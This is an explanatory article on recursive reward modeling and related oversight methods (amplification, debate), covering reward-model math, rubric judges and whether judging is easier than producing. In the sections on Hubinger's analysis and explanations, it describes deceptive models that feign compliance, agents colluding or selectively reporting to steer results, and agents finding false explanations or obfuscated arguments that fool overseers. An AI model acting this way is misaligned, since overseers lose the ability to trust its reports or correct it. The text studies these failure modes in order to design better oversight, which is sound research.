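# Recursive reward modeling and its limits for tasks that are hard to ground empirically

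## Reward models and the limits of unaided human feedback

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed training a series of systems in which each one helps a person judge the work of the next. The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer. RLHF depends on people being able to tell which output is better.

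A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action, based on what it has observed so far. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and for a language model the action is usually a whole piece of text. A reward is a number that scores an action or its result. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it receives more reward.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates all three with a thermostat. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the thermostat settles on heating when the room is cold and stopping when it is warm, because those choices earned more reward. It learns this without being told how to heat the room, but someone still has to write down the reward, which takes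 one line for a thermostat.

For most work that people want done, nobody can write a reward function. Leike and colleagues point out that answering emails and running a business don't come with a score or a winner, as video games and board games do. Success is defined only by the intentions of the person who wants the job done. They therefore propose reward modeling, which trains a second model to predict that person's judgements and uses its predictions as the reward.

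### Learning a reward from comparisons

Researchers usually collect those judgements by showing a person two outputs for the same prompt and asking which is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons are often easier to make and more reliable than absolute scores, such as marks out of ten.

The reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, then has to turn many such choices into a score r for any output. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

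P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If output a has a score of 2 and output b a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is about 73%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if the person chose b. An improbable choice therefore changes the scores more than a probable one.

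The labeller judges only the finished output and need not know how to produce it. Reinforcement learning has to work out which of the system's many choices led to a good result. Leike and colleagues therefore hoped that reward modeling could train systems to outperform their teachers, which is harder when the teacher has to demonstrate the task. Reward modeling also saves labour, because reinforcement learning may need an enormous number of scored attempts, and a trained reward model can score them without a person looking at each one.

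The formula assumes that every output has one underlying quality and that people report it with some noise, but actual labels are messier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable labellers may disagree, one may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, and one may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The usual test of a reward model is whether it predicts comparisons held back from training. This test can detect when the model mispredicts the labellers' choices, but not when the labellers misjudged the outputs, because it treats their choices as correct.

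### Training the policy against the score

Developers then have the policy produce outputs for a set of prompts, use the reward model to score each output, and adjust the policy towards the ones that scored well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that ChatGPT was modelled on, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

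The policy does not start from nothing. It starts as a language model that can already write and follow instructions, and developers want to keep those abilities. They also have reason to distrust the reward model on outputs unlike any that labellers compared. A policy that trains too long against an imperfect score can end up with higher scores and worse outputs, a failure called over-optimisation. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, give it in its common form:

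maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's output, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two policies spread probability over possible outputs and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. If training would raise the average score by 2 points at a divergence of 10, a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 1, which is less than the gain, while a β of 0.3 gives a penalty of 3, which is more than the gain.

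The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit mistakes in the reward model, but does not correct them. Lambert reports that many developers have dropped it when training models to reason through mathematics and code, partly because the rewards used there are harder to exploit.

### Where rewards come from now

Reward for language models originally came from human comparisons. Developers now also get it from automatic checks and from judge models that score outputs against written criteria.

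One reason is cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels largely averages out the noise but doesn't remove the bias. Human data presumably has low bias only where labellers can see what they are judging.

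An automatic check is a program that decides whether an output is right. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract its final answer and compare it with 77. If it is asked for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, unit tests can run the function and confirm that the tenth value is 55. In formal mathematics, a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. The reward is commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. These checks take little compute, and flattery in an output doesn't affect the result. However, they work only when a program can test what makes an output right. Unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down, and there is no unit test for whether an explanation of opportunity cost is good.

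For open-ended tasks, developers have increasingly turned to rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each scored separately, and the reward as a weighted sum of those scores. The scorer is usually a judge model, a language model that stands in for the human evaluator. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt requesting suggestions of five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its first criterion is that the response names exactly five, which anyone can check by counting. A later criterion, that the language stimulates curiosity, is closer to a matter of taste.

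*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to calculate the reward. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, with positive weights for desirable properties and negative weights for undesirable ones. A response earns the absolute value of the weight for each desirable property it has and each undesirable one it avoids. Dividing this total by the sum of all the absolute weights gives a reward between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a rubric has two desirable properties, weighted 5 and 3, and one undesirable property, weighted −2. A response that has the first desirable property, lacks the second and avoids the undesirable one gets a reward of (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

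Large developers combine these sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with a judge guided by rubrics. The policy itself serves as the judge and is trained to produce and judge responses together. DeepSeek reports needing only a small set of human annotations.

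For tasks without an automatic check, human judgement has mostly moved to an earlier stage, where people must decide what belongs in the rubric and whether the judge applies it properly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the quality of the verifier. In the experiments in *Judging the Judges* (2026), changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed produced meaningfully different policies.

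Mahan and colleagues measured how well a language model could judge answers without training on human-style preference labels. They asked a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, to pick the better of two answers. Its picks matched the dataset's preference labels 52% of the time when it answered immediately, barely above chance, and 68% when it reasoned first. Conventional reward models trained on the labels reached 73 to 74%, as did the judge once it had trained on them too. Results from a small 2024 model are weak evidence of how well today's judges perform. The more lasting point is that the experiment defined "better" as closer to a set of preference labels, which some person or system had to supply.

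*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) addresses the task of rewriting search queries for collections of specialist documents. Only specialists can label this task, because a good rewrite depends on regulatory nuance and an institution's own vocabulary, and they have too little time to label at the scale reinforcement learning needs. The paper proposes having experts grade a small sample and explain their grades, turning the explanations into a rubric, and comparing grades based on the rubric with further expert judgements before training begins. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but it works only if the experts can recognise a good rewrite.

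### Work that people cannot compare

The comparison formula shows how the reward signal weakens when labellers cannot reliably tell which of two outputs is better. If they pick the truly better output 73% of the time, the score gap that best fits their labels is about 1 in its favour. At 60%, the gap shrinks to about 0.4. At 50%, when labellers are guessing, the gap is zero, and training on the scores does not push the policy towards the better output.

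Labellers can also do worse than chance. If the worse output is longer, smoother or more confident, they may pick the better one only 40% of the time. The reward model then learns a reward gap of about 0.4 in favour of the worse output, and training pushes the policy towards it. Collecting more labels of the same kind only reinforces the error.

Leike and colleagues write that people may be unable to evaluate a result directly because it is extremely technical, highly complex, very high-dimensional, delayed in its effects, or otherwise unfamiliar.

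Their technical example is x86 machine code, the numeric instructions that a common family of processors executes directly. Two versions of a routine are just long strings of bytes, and a programmer who would spot a bug in readable source code within a minute may see nothing wrong in either. Running both versions would help, at least on the inputs someone thinks to try.

A reviewer comparing two designs for a corporate network may understand every setting on every machine and still be unable to tell which design is more secure. Security depends on how thousands of settings interact, and nobody can keep them all in mind at once.

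One example of a high-dimensional result is a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Even a small language model produces thousands of them for every word it reads. A labeller comparing two sets of activations would see columns of numbers, with no obvious way to tell which set is better.

Proposals for introducing a new gene into an ecosystem are hard to judge because their consequences take years to appear. Even an excellent ecologist with plenty of time would have to choose between two proposals before seeing the results. Since the reward is needed during training, it has to be based on the ecologist's forecast.

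The introduction to Leike and colleagues' paper contains a good example of the unfamiliar, although they do not present it as one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, once played a move, now called move 37, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A panel of strong players comparing move 37 with a conventional alternative would probably have chosen the conventional one, and a reward model trained on such panels would have taught the program not to play it. AlphaGo avoided this problem because Go has a winner, so the program did not need the panel's approval. A business strategy or research plan as strange as move 37 might have no such result to show that it was right.

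Better-paid labellers with more time would help with the machine code and perhaps with the network. They would help much less with the gene, where the evidence does not exist yet, or with a move that experts reject because of their training. As AI systems improve, more of their output is likely to be work that no labeller can assess in a reasonable time. Leike and colleagues set out to solve the problem of how a person can give a useful reward for work they cannot judge alone.

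## How recursive reward modeling works

Leike and colleagues propose giving this person, whom they call the user, an AI assistant. They would train the assistant by reward modeling too, but on an easier task. The procedure starts with an agent, A1, whose work the user can judge without help, so ordinary reward modeling is enough to train it.

Next the user wants an agent, A2, for a task whose results are too hard to judge unaided. A1 helps the user judge them. The assisted judgements train a new reward model, which trains A2. A2 can then help the user judge a third agent, and so on. Step k always runs in the same way:

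1. Agent A(k) attempts its task and produces outcomes.
2. Agent A(k−1) examines the outcomes and tells the user about them.
3. The user judges the outcomes with this help.
4. The judgements train a reward model.
5. Reinforcement learning trains A(k) to score well with that reward model.

Leike and colleagues mention that this help can include supplying relevant information, summarizing large amounts of data, interpreting what goes on inside A(k), and solving sub-problems that the user has separated out. For the corporate network that no reviewer can keep in mind at once, an assistant might list every machine that accepts outside connections, and the reviewer could check the list one entry at a time.

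The assistant A(k−1) needs a simpler and narrower job than the agent A(k), because otherwise the user would find the assistant as hard to judge as the agent. Leike explains in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if judging is easier than doing, an assistant that only helps with judging has an easier job than the agent, and its work is easier to judge.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) represents the user's feedback as the output of a process G, which turns the agent's past behaviour and the user's unobserved preferences into training data. Recursion changes only G, which now includes the earlier agents as well as the user. The reward model receives only the data, with no information about how they were produced. If one of those agents misleads the user, the reward model therefore can't distinguish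 the resulting mistake from the user's preferences.

Leike and colleagues think it may make more sense to train the agents together than one after another, though the method is clearest when described in sequence. An assistant trained only on novels by people would learn to find the mistakes people make, but an AI novelist might make different ones. If both agents train at once, the assistant practises on the drafts it will have to examine. The agents can also share weights, the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network, so that a single network does both jobs. They can also be copies of one agent playing against each other.

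### A novelist and its assistant

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading each novel to judge it is slow and expensive, so an assistant summarizes the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and judges how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs concerns one aspect of the book and takes far less writing than a novel. Leike and colleagues note that most educated people could do them.

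A numerical example, with invented numbers, shows how such help changes the labels. Suppose A1's only job is to find passages in a manuscript that contradict each other and report them with page references.

To train A1, the developers have it produce two lists of three reports each on the same manuscript, and the user picks the better list. According to one report, the heroine's brother drowns on page 41 and signs a will on page 212. The user checks both pages and confirms this. According to another, the heroine's eyes are green on page 12 and grey on page 190, but page 190 describes her mother. Each report takes two minutes to check, so a comparison takes 12 minutes, and 100 hours of work yield 500 comparisons. The user picks the better list 95% of the time without reading the rest of the manuscript, but does not find out about contradictions that both lists missed.

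A2 then writes two 300-page drafts from the same prompt. Reading both would take the user about 16 hours. With one hour to skim them, the user picks the better draft 55% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

A1 helps the user by listing the ten most serious contradictions it has found in each draft. The user checks all 20 in 40 minutes and spends the remaining 20 minutes of the hour sampling the prose. In half of the pairs, a listed contradiction is bad enough to decide the comparison, and the user picks the better draft 95% of the time. In the other half, none is, and the user's accuracy stays at 55%. Overall accuracy rises to 75%, so 1,000 comparisons contain about 250 wrong labels instead of 450. A user who read every draft in full could compare only 62 pairs in the same 1,000 hours.

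Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the extra accuracy raises the score gap that best fits the labels from 0.2 to 2.9 in the pairs that the reports settle, but the gap stays at 0.2 in the other pairs. Training therefore pushes A2 strongly towards coherent plots and only weakly towards anything else the user values. The paper's assistant covers more aspects of the book than this one, and Leike and colleagues warn that an agent may change any unassessed aspect in an undesirable direction.

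The reward model for A2 also has a harder task than the user. Unless the developers give it A1's reports, it has to predict from the draft alone what the user would conclude after reading those reports.

The paper's second example is an agent that runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper. An assistant reviews whether the agent ran the experiments correctly and whether the write-up reports the results accurately and is clear, novel and interesting. Leike and colleagues point out that peer reviewers routinely judge research that took much more work to produce than to review. Some of the assistant's findings are easier for the user to confirm than others. The user can check a claim that a graph contradicts the data, but the claim that a result is uninteresting is mostly an opinion that the user has to decide whether to trust.

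Leike and colleagues also compare the method to a company in which managers only have to evaluate the people under them and raise or cut their pay. Other teams help with the evaluations, and each manager's own evaluation depends on how the team performs. The user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and instructs the chief executive. As the hierarchy grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluating and leaves more of the details to systems that have earned the user's trust. If every employee is very competent, which is a big assumption, such a company could solve problems that no person could solve alone, or even evaluate quickly. Real companies also have sales figures, which can show that something is wrong even when every manager is satisfied.

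### What the method splits up

Recursive reward modeling divides the evaluation of a task into smaller parts, rather than the task itself. When Vika (2018), in *New safety research agenda*, announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how the method would handle the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, imagining that one agent would split it into 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 and the results would be added at the end. Leike replied that this sounded like a different approach, in which a system imitates the way an expert reasons. In recursive reward modeling, he wrote, "Decomposition only happens on the evaluation" of the agent's task.

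A2 would arrive at 10 by whatever method it had learned. A1 might then help the user check the answer by pointing out that 1 + 2 is 3, 3 + 4 is 7, and 3 + 7 is 10.

In Leike's own example, A2 proposes a plan and A1 names its greatest weakness (this is the paper's numbering, which his comment reverses). The user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly. If the user can only pass or fail the plan, A2 wins when it passes and A1 wins when it fails. Training then favours plans that survive the strongest objection A1 can find. Leike and colleagues also use this pattern in an analogy with complexity theory.

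This distinction leaves A2 free to work in ways that no person would think of. The user and the assistant have to divide up the work of judging a novel, but nobody has to know how to divide up the writing. Users may comment on how the agent reached its result, but the method does not require it.

Other systems divide the task itself. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes training one policy to break a task into subtasks, hand them to other agents running the same policy, and write rubrics for scoring the work. Those agents can split their subtasks again. Training adjusts the rubrics so that the rankings they produce fit verified outcomes. Leike and colleagues aimed their method at tasks whose outcomes the user cannot readily verify, so its training signal has to come from the user's assisted judgement.

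### Iterated amplification and debate

The forum reader described something close to iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) had proposed at OpenAI a month earlier in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human expert, H, answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, X. H thinks of a useful subquestion, X answers it, and after a few rounds H combines the answers. This team is called Amplify^H(X). X then learns to predict the team's final answer without going through the subquestions. As X improves, the team can answer slightly harder questions, and X learns from those answers in turn.

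Leike and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. The expert might ask for the population, the number of pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. If there are six million people who each eat two pineapples a year, and pineapples are stored for one week, there are about 230,000 pineapples in Denmark at any time. The model would learn to give that figure straight away.

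Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model has to work out where an item ends up after 64 items are shuffled the same way, say, 16 times. That question can be split in two: where the item is after eight shuffles, and where an item starting from that position ends up after eight more. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits up questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

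The two methods differ in what the new agent learns from. In the puzzle experiments, X copies the team's answers, so it can at best match the team. In recursive reward modeling, the agent tries things and keeps what the team judges to be good. It can find a solution that the team would never have thought of, as long as the team recognises it as good, but it can also find a bad solution that the team mistakes for a good one.

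The difference shrinks when the question is itself about evaluation. Christiano and colleagues discuss comparing two designs for a public transit system. H might ask copies of X to compare the designs' costs and usefulness and to search each design for risks. If developers used H's verdicts to train a reward model, and used that model to train an agent that designs transit systems, they would be doing recursive reward modeling. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications, developers would learn a reward function from the team of H and the copies of X instead of imitating its answers.

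Wei Dai asked under Vika's post whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively. Leike answered that he was not entirely sure. While developing the method, his group had understood amplification to mean imitating expert reasoning.

Christiano then explained that he meant something more general, in which two steps alternate. Amplification makes an agent more capable, for example by letting several copies work on parts of a problem. Distillation uses the stronger but slower result to train an efficient new agent. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this framework, although he believed Leike's group had arrived at it mostly independently. Leike and colleagues describe it similarly in the paper, as iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning. Wei Dai was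 therefore largely right about how the ideas relate.

A method in this family is not necessarily safe. Christiano hoped that neither step would make an agent stop acting as people intended, and he expected at least one of the two to contain almost all of the difficulty.

Debate is a less closely related method. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and each agent trains to win. Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The method relies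 on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

An assistant that names the greatest weakness in a plan does much the same thing as Alice when she brings up the passport, and Leike acknowledged the similarity. He added that in recursive reward modeling the human is closer to the process, verdicts can be more than a simple pass or fail, and the material doesn't have to be text. The assistant also doesn't have to be an opponent. For example, it can summarize a plot without taking a side.

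Recursive reward modeling also makes it harder than debate does to match the models' strength. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other could not refute. This is easy to arrange in debate, since both debaters can be copies of one network. In recursive reward modeling, the assistant comes from an earlier step and has learned a narrower job. It only has to find faults, but whether that advantage makes up for being weaker depends on the task.

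In one respect, recursive reward modeling resembles debate more than amplification. In the basic form of amplification, a person has to think of the subquestions, or at least show a model how to. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can work even when no human could find the right question, because the opposing agent looks for it. In recursive reward modeling, a trained assistant that searches for weaknesses does the same for the user. Christiano commented on Vika's post that debate does not obviously fit his framework, but that he and Irving believed the two approaches were nearly equivalent, so probably both would work or neither would.

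### Where the recursion leads

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked what these methods would produce if training worked perfectly and went on forever. When a model learns by imitating a human who can consult the model, the limit is an enormous tree of humans consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The humans may make mistakes or behave badly, but the tree contains only humans, and developers have some control over what those humans do.

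Hubinger treats recursive reward modeling as the same loop with a different training step, in which the agents are one model at successive stages. In the limit, this gives a tree in which humans alternate with models. At the top is a model that learned to satisfy a human who consults an earlier model, which learned to satisfy a human who consulted a still earlier one, and so on down. Each model does whatever earned the most reward from the level below it, which need not involve thinking as a human would. Hubinger therefore finds it hard to picture clearly what the whole tree would do, and calls it a very open question whether the result would be aligned, meaning that it would act as people intend.

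Models trained with recursive reward modeling can consider ideas that no human would produce. They can also learn strategies that produce results only after a long time, because reward modeling can reward the outcome of a whole series of actions. Hubinger notes that both abilities could make the system more useful but also more dangerous. He also worries that training could produce deceptive models, which appear to do what their overseers want while pursuing something else.

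The models in the tree could also compete with one another. If each model has its own preferences about the final output, each has a reason to influence the others. For instance, an A1 that prefers one novel might report the contradictions in only one draft. Hubinger calls this jockeying for control of the tree, and expects it to make the system less capable as well as less safe.

As a safeguard, Hubinger considers verifying that every model is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the reward from its current step or task. Checking this for single steps may be impossible, because the reward can depend on a series of steps. Checking it for whole tasks might work but could be harder. His version of the method also trains the models to lower the chance of catastrophic behaviour, as judged by a human with the model's help. Leike and colleagues make user comments on an agent's reasoning optional,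 and warn that these may be difficult to give if people cannot interpret the model.

Hubinger's analysis shows that having a human at every level does not guarantee good behavior, because a model that no human fully understands sits between each human and the next. But he ran no experiments, and the analysis concerns an ideal limit that no real system reaches, so it does not show that a hierarchy of two or three agents would behave badly.

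### Assumptions and scope

The first of Leike and colleagues' two assumptions is "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They reason that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has already done well with concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog. Given enough labelled data, a model should be able to learn the vague concepts that make up a person's intentions.

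The second assumption is that for many tasks people care about, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This lets users train agents to do things the users could not do themselves. It also makes the assistant's job easier than the agent's, so the recursion can start from simple tasks and work up. The chain has to begin with a job that the user can judge alone, which in the invented example was looking up two pages and seeing whether they disagreed. Leike and colleagues suggest that if both assumptions hold and errors do not build up from one level to the next, one could argue for the whole hierarchy as in a proof by induction, where the first case is true and each case implies the next.

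Wei Dai objected on the forum that the user's own judgement may be sound only in familiar situations. He compared such a user to an AI that gives sensible answers in a narrow range of cases and, outside that range, a mix of "I don't know" and random guesses. An agent that acted on those answers everywhere would count as aligned under a naive definition, but many people would find its actions unacceptable. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it lay outside the paper, which deals with aligning one agent to one user. Wei Dai doubted that the two problems could be separated so neatly. His objection bears on the first assumption because a model can learn a user's intentions accurately only where the user has settled intentions.

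Leike and colleagues also leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh different people's preferences. They present the paper as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale, and stress that it is not a plan guaranteed to achieve alignment.

In 2018, Jan Leike and his colleagues wanted techniques that could scale to agents with superhuman performance across a wide variety of domains. Leike, by then at OpenAI, set a more modest goal in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that recursive reward modeling would not scale indefinitely, but that it only needed to scale far enough for people to supervise a large amount of alignment research done by AI.

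## Is judging an outcome easier than producing it?

Recursive reward modeling depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Jan Leike called this the central claim of reward modeling in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). As an example, he said he can tell from a video whether an agent is doing a backflip, although he can't do one himself.

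For recursive reward modeling to work, the user's assisted verdicts must be correct as well as save effort, since a verdict that takes little effort can still be wrong.

### What "easier" can mean

Leike and colleagues allow "easier" to mean less labour, fewer insights, or lower difficulty in the sense of computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

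Judging an outcome often takes far less work than producing it. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a website like Instagram. A team of engineers needs many years to write it, but a visitor can quickly check whether it works. However, the visitor learns only that the photos load, not whether a thief could steal the passwords.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post on the theory of debate, has a better example of an easy judgment that went wrong. Robert Moses, who held no elected office, drafted laws for New York State. Reading them took less work than writing them, but the legislators who read, sponsored and passed them did not know how much power a few key phrases gave Moses.

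Judging an outcome instead of producing it can save much more labour than insight. Following a finished proof usually takes fewer new ideas than finding it. But a mathematician judging a colleague's new definition has to see why it is the useful one, which may take the same insight the colleague needed, even though it saves months of work.

### The analogy with complexity theory

The most formal support for the assumption is an analogy that Leike and colleagues take from Irving and colleagues. The agent proposes a behaviour x, and the user's verdict φ(x) is either pass or fail. The agent's task is to show that ∃x φ(x), which means "there is an x that passes".

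Their example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The task is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once, given the towns and the roads between them. With 20 towns there are about 60 million billion possible orders. Some methods are much faster than trying them all, but the time every known method takes in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of towns. Checking a proposed trip is easy because it only requires looking up 20 roads and making sure that no town is missing or repeated.

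This problem belongs to a class called NP. Whenever the answer to an NP problem is yes, there is a short certificate, in this case the route, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption.

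An assistant lets the user handle a harder kind of problem. Suppose an agent has to place a city's fire stations so that an engine can reach every address within ten minutes, even if any ten roads are closed. A city with 1,000 roads has about 10²³ sets of ten, so the user can't check them all. But the user can check a single case, such as whether an engine still reaches the hospital in time when the two bridges and eight particular streets are closed.

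The agent proposes a set of stations, x, and the assistant replies with the most damaging set of closures it can find, y. The user checks only that case. The agent succeeds if

∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "there is a plan x such that for every objection y, the plan survives".

If the user can't work out the best detour, another agent can propose one, z. The statement becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z), meaning there is a plan such that every set of closures has a fast enough detour. Each level of recursion adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very general range of tasks, because mathematicians can write practically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of such switches.

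That last step is weak, because writing a statement in this form does not make it possible to settle. "For every input, there is a step at which this program stops" switches only once, from "for every" to "there is", but no procedure can decide for every program whether it is true. The parallel with NP holds only if the plans and objections are short and the final check is quick.

### What the analogy assumes

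NP problems are, by definition, problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. In the essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the analogy to NP therefore shows only that checking a solution is easier than finding one for problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops.

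A commenter argued that a sensible client would ask for a program that obviously stops, and send back anything else. This answers the counterexample as long as the client can recognise the obvious cases. Wentworth replied that someone who wants to deceive the client will look for programs that only seem to be obvious cases.

The client could also demand a proof along with the program, but a proof helps only if the client can state what it has to prove. Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) illustrates this with a person choosing the best refrigerator by their own long-term values. That person could not write down a test that the right refrigerator would pass. If an AI handed them a proof, they could not tell whether its assumptions about their values were correct. As a commenter observed, this is not a very hard problem in the sense of complexity theory.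 Nobody has stated it as a computational problem, so the theory is little help in judging how hard it is to check. Much of the open-ended work that motivates recursive reward modeling also lacks a formal statement.

The analogy also assumes perfect play. "For every objection" covers all possible objections, but a trained assistant raises only the ones it finds. If it overlooks the one set of closures that cuts off the hospital, the user approves a bad plan. Christiano made this point in the forum discussion of the 2018 paper, calling the analogy loose because training does not really find the best action at each level.

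### Yes-or-no questions

Leike and colleagues make an exception for outcomes that are a single yes or no, which may be no easier to judge than to produce. For example, if an agent reports that a corporate network is secure, a user who could tell whether that is correct could have answered the question without the agent.

Their solution is to ask for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. This works well when the agent answers that the network is insecure, because it can name an open connection for the user to try. It works less well when the agent answers that the network is secure, because the explanation has to rule out every possible attack.

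Complexity theory has the same asymmetry. A specific route proves that a round trip exists, but nobody knows of a short proof that works in general when none exists. A commenter on Wentworth's first essay noted that "this plan contains no hidden message" is a claim of the harder kind, because seeing the plan doesn't make the claim easy to check. Safety claims often likewise assert that something is absent.

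Asking for explanations also gives the agent more ways to be wrong and still be rewarded. There are only two possible answers, but countless explanations for each. If one false explanation in a thousand would convince the user, an agent that tries a thousand independent false ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does, and training then makes similar explanations more common. Asking for explanations therefore works only if true explanations are more convincing than the best false ones the agent can find, which is a stronger condition than explanations being easy to check.

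Recursive reward modeling relies on the assistant to expose the false explanation. Leike made the basic case for this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk at an alignment workshop. People are bad at finding bugs in code, but a programmer can fairly easily check a model's claim about which input triggers a bug and which line is responsible. This moves most of the difficulty to the assistant, which has to find the flaw.

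### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described "obfuscated arguments", which defeat this kind of help. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, with one debater assigned to defend a wrong answer. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not say which step was wrong.

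They give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors (other than itself).

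The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false, but not which. Someone who could always tell could repeatedly halve the range and find a factor after about a thousand rounds. Much of the world's encryption relies on large numbers being hard to factor, so the honest debater can't be expected to always tell which claim is false.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof that the quick test works, saying that some step must be wrong but it is hard to tell which. The judge then sees two complicated arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains an error. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time.

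Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that checking the proof of the test is not. They were more worried about the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. In some of these debates, the judge would have needed at least 99% confidence in individual steps to favour the honest side. Even that may not be enough, because if an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right.

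This matters for recursive reward modeling because the assistant has the role of the honest debater. After seeing many similar plans, it may have good reason to think a plan will fail but no specific flaw to show the user. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument for a layperson to check step by step. The assistant gets nothing for such knowledge if the user rewards only confirmed flaws, but if the user also rewards unsupported suspicion, it can earn reward by being suspicious of everything.

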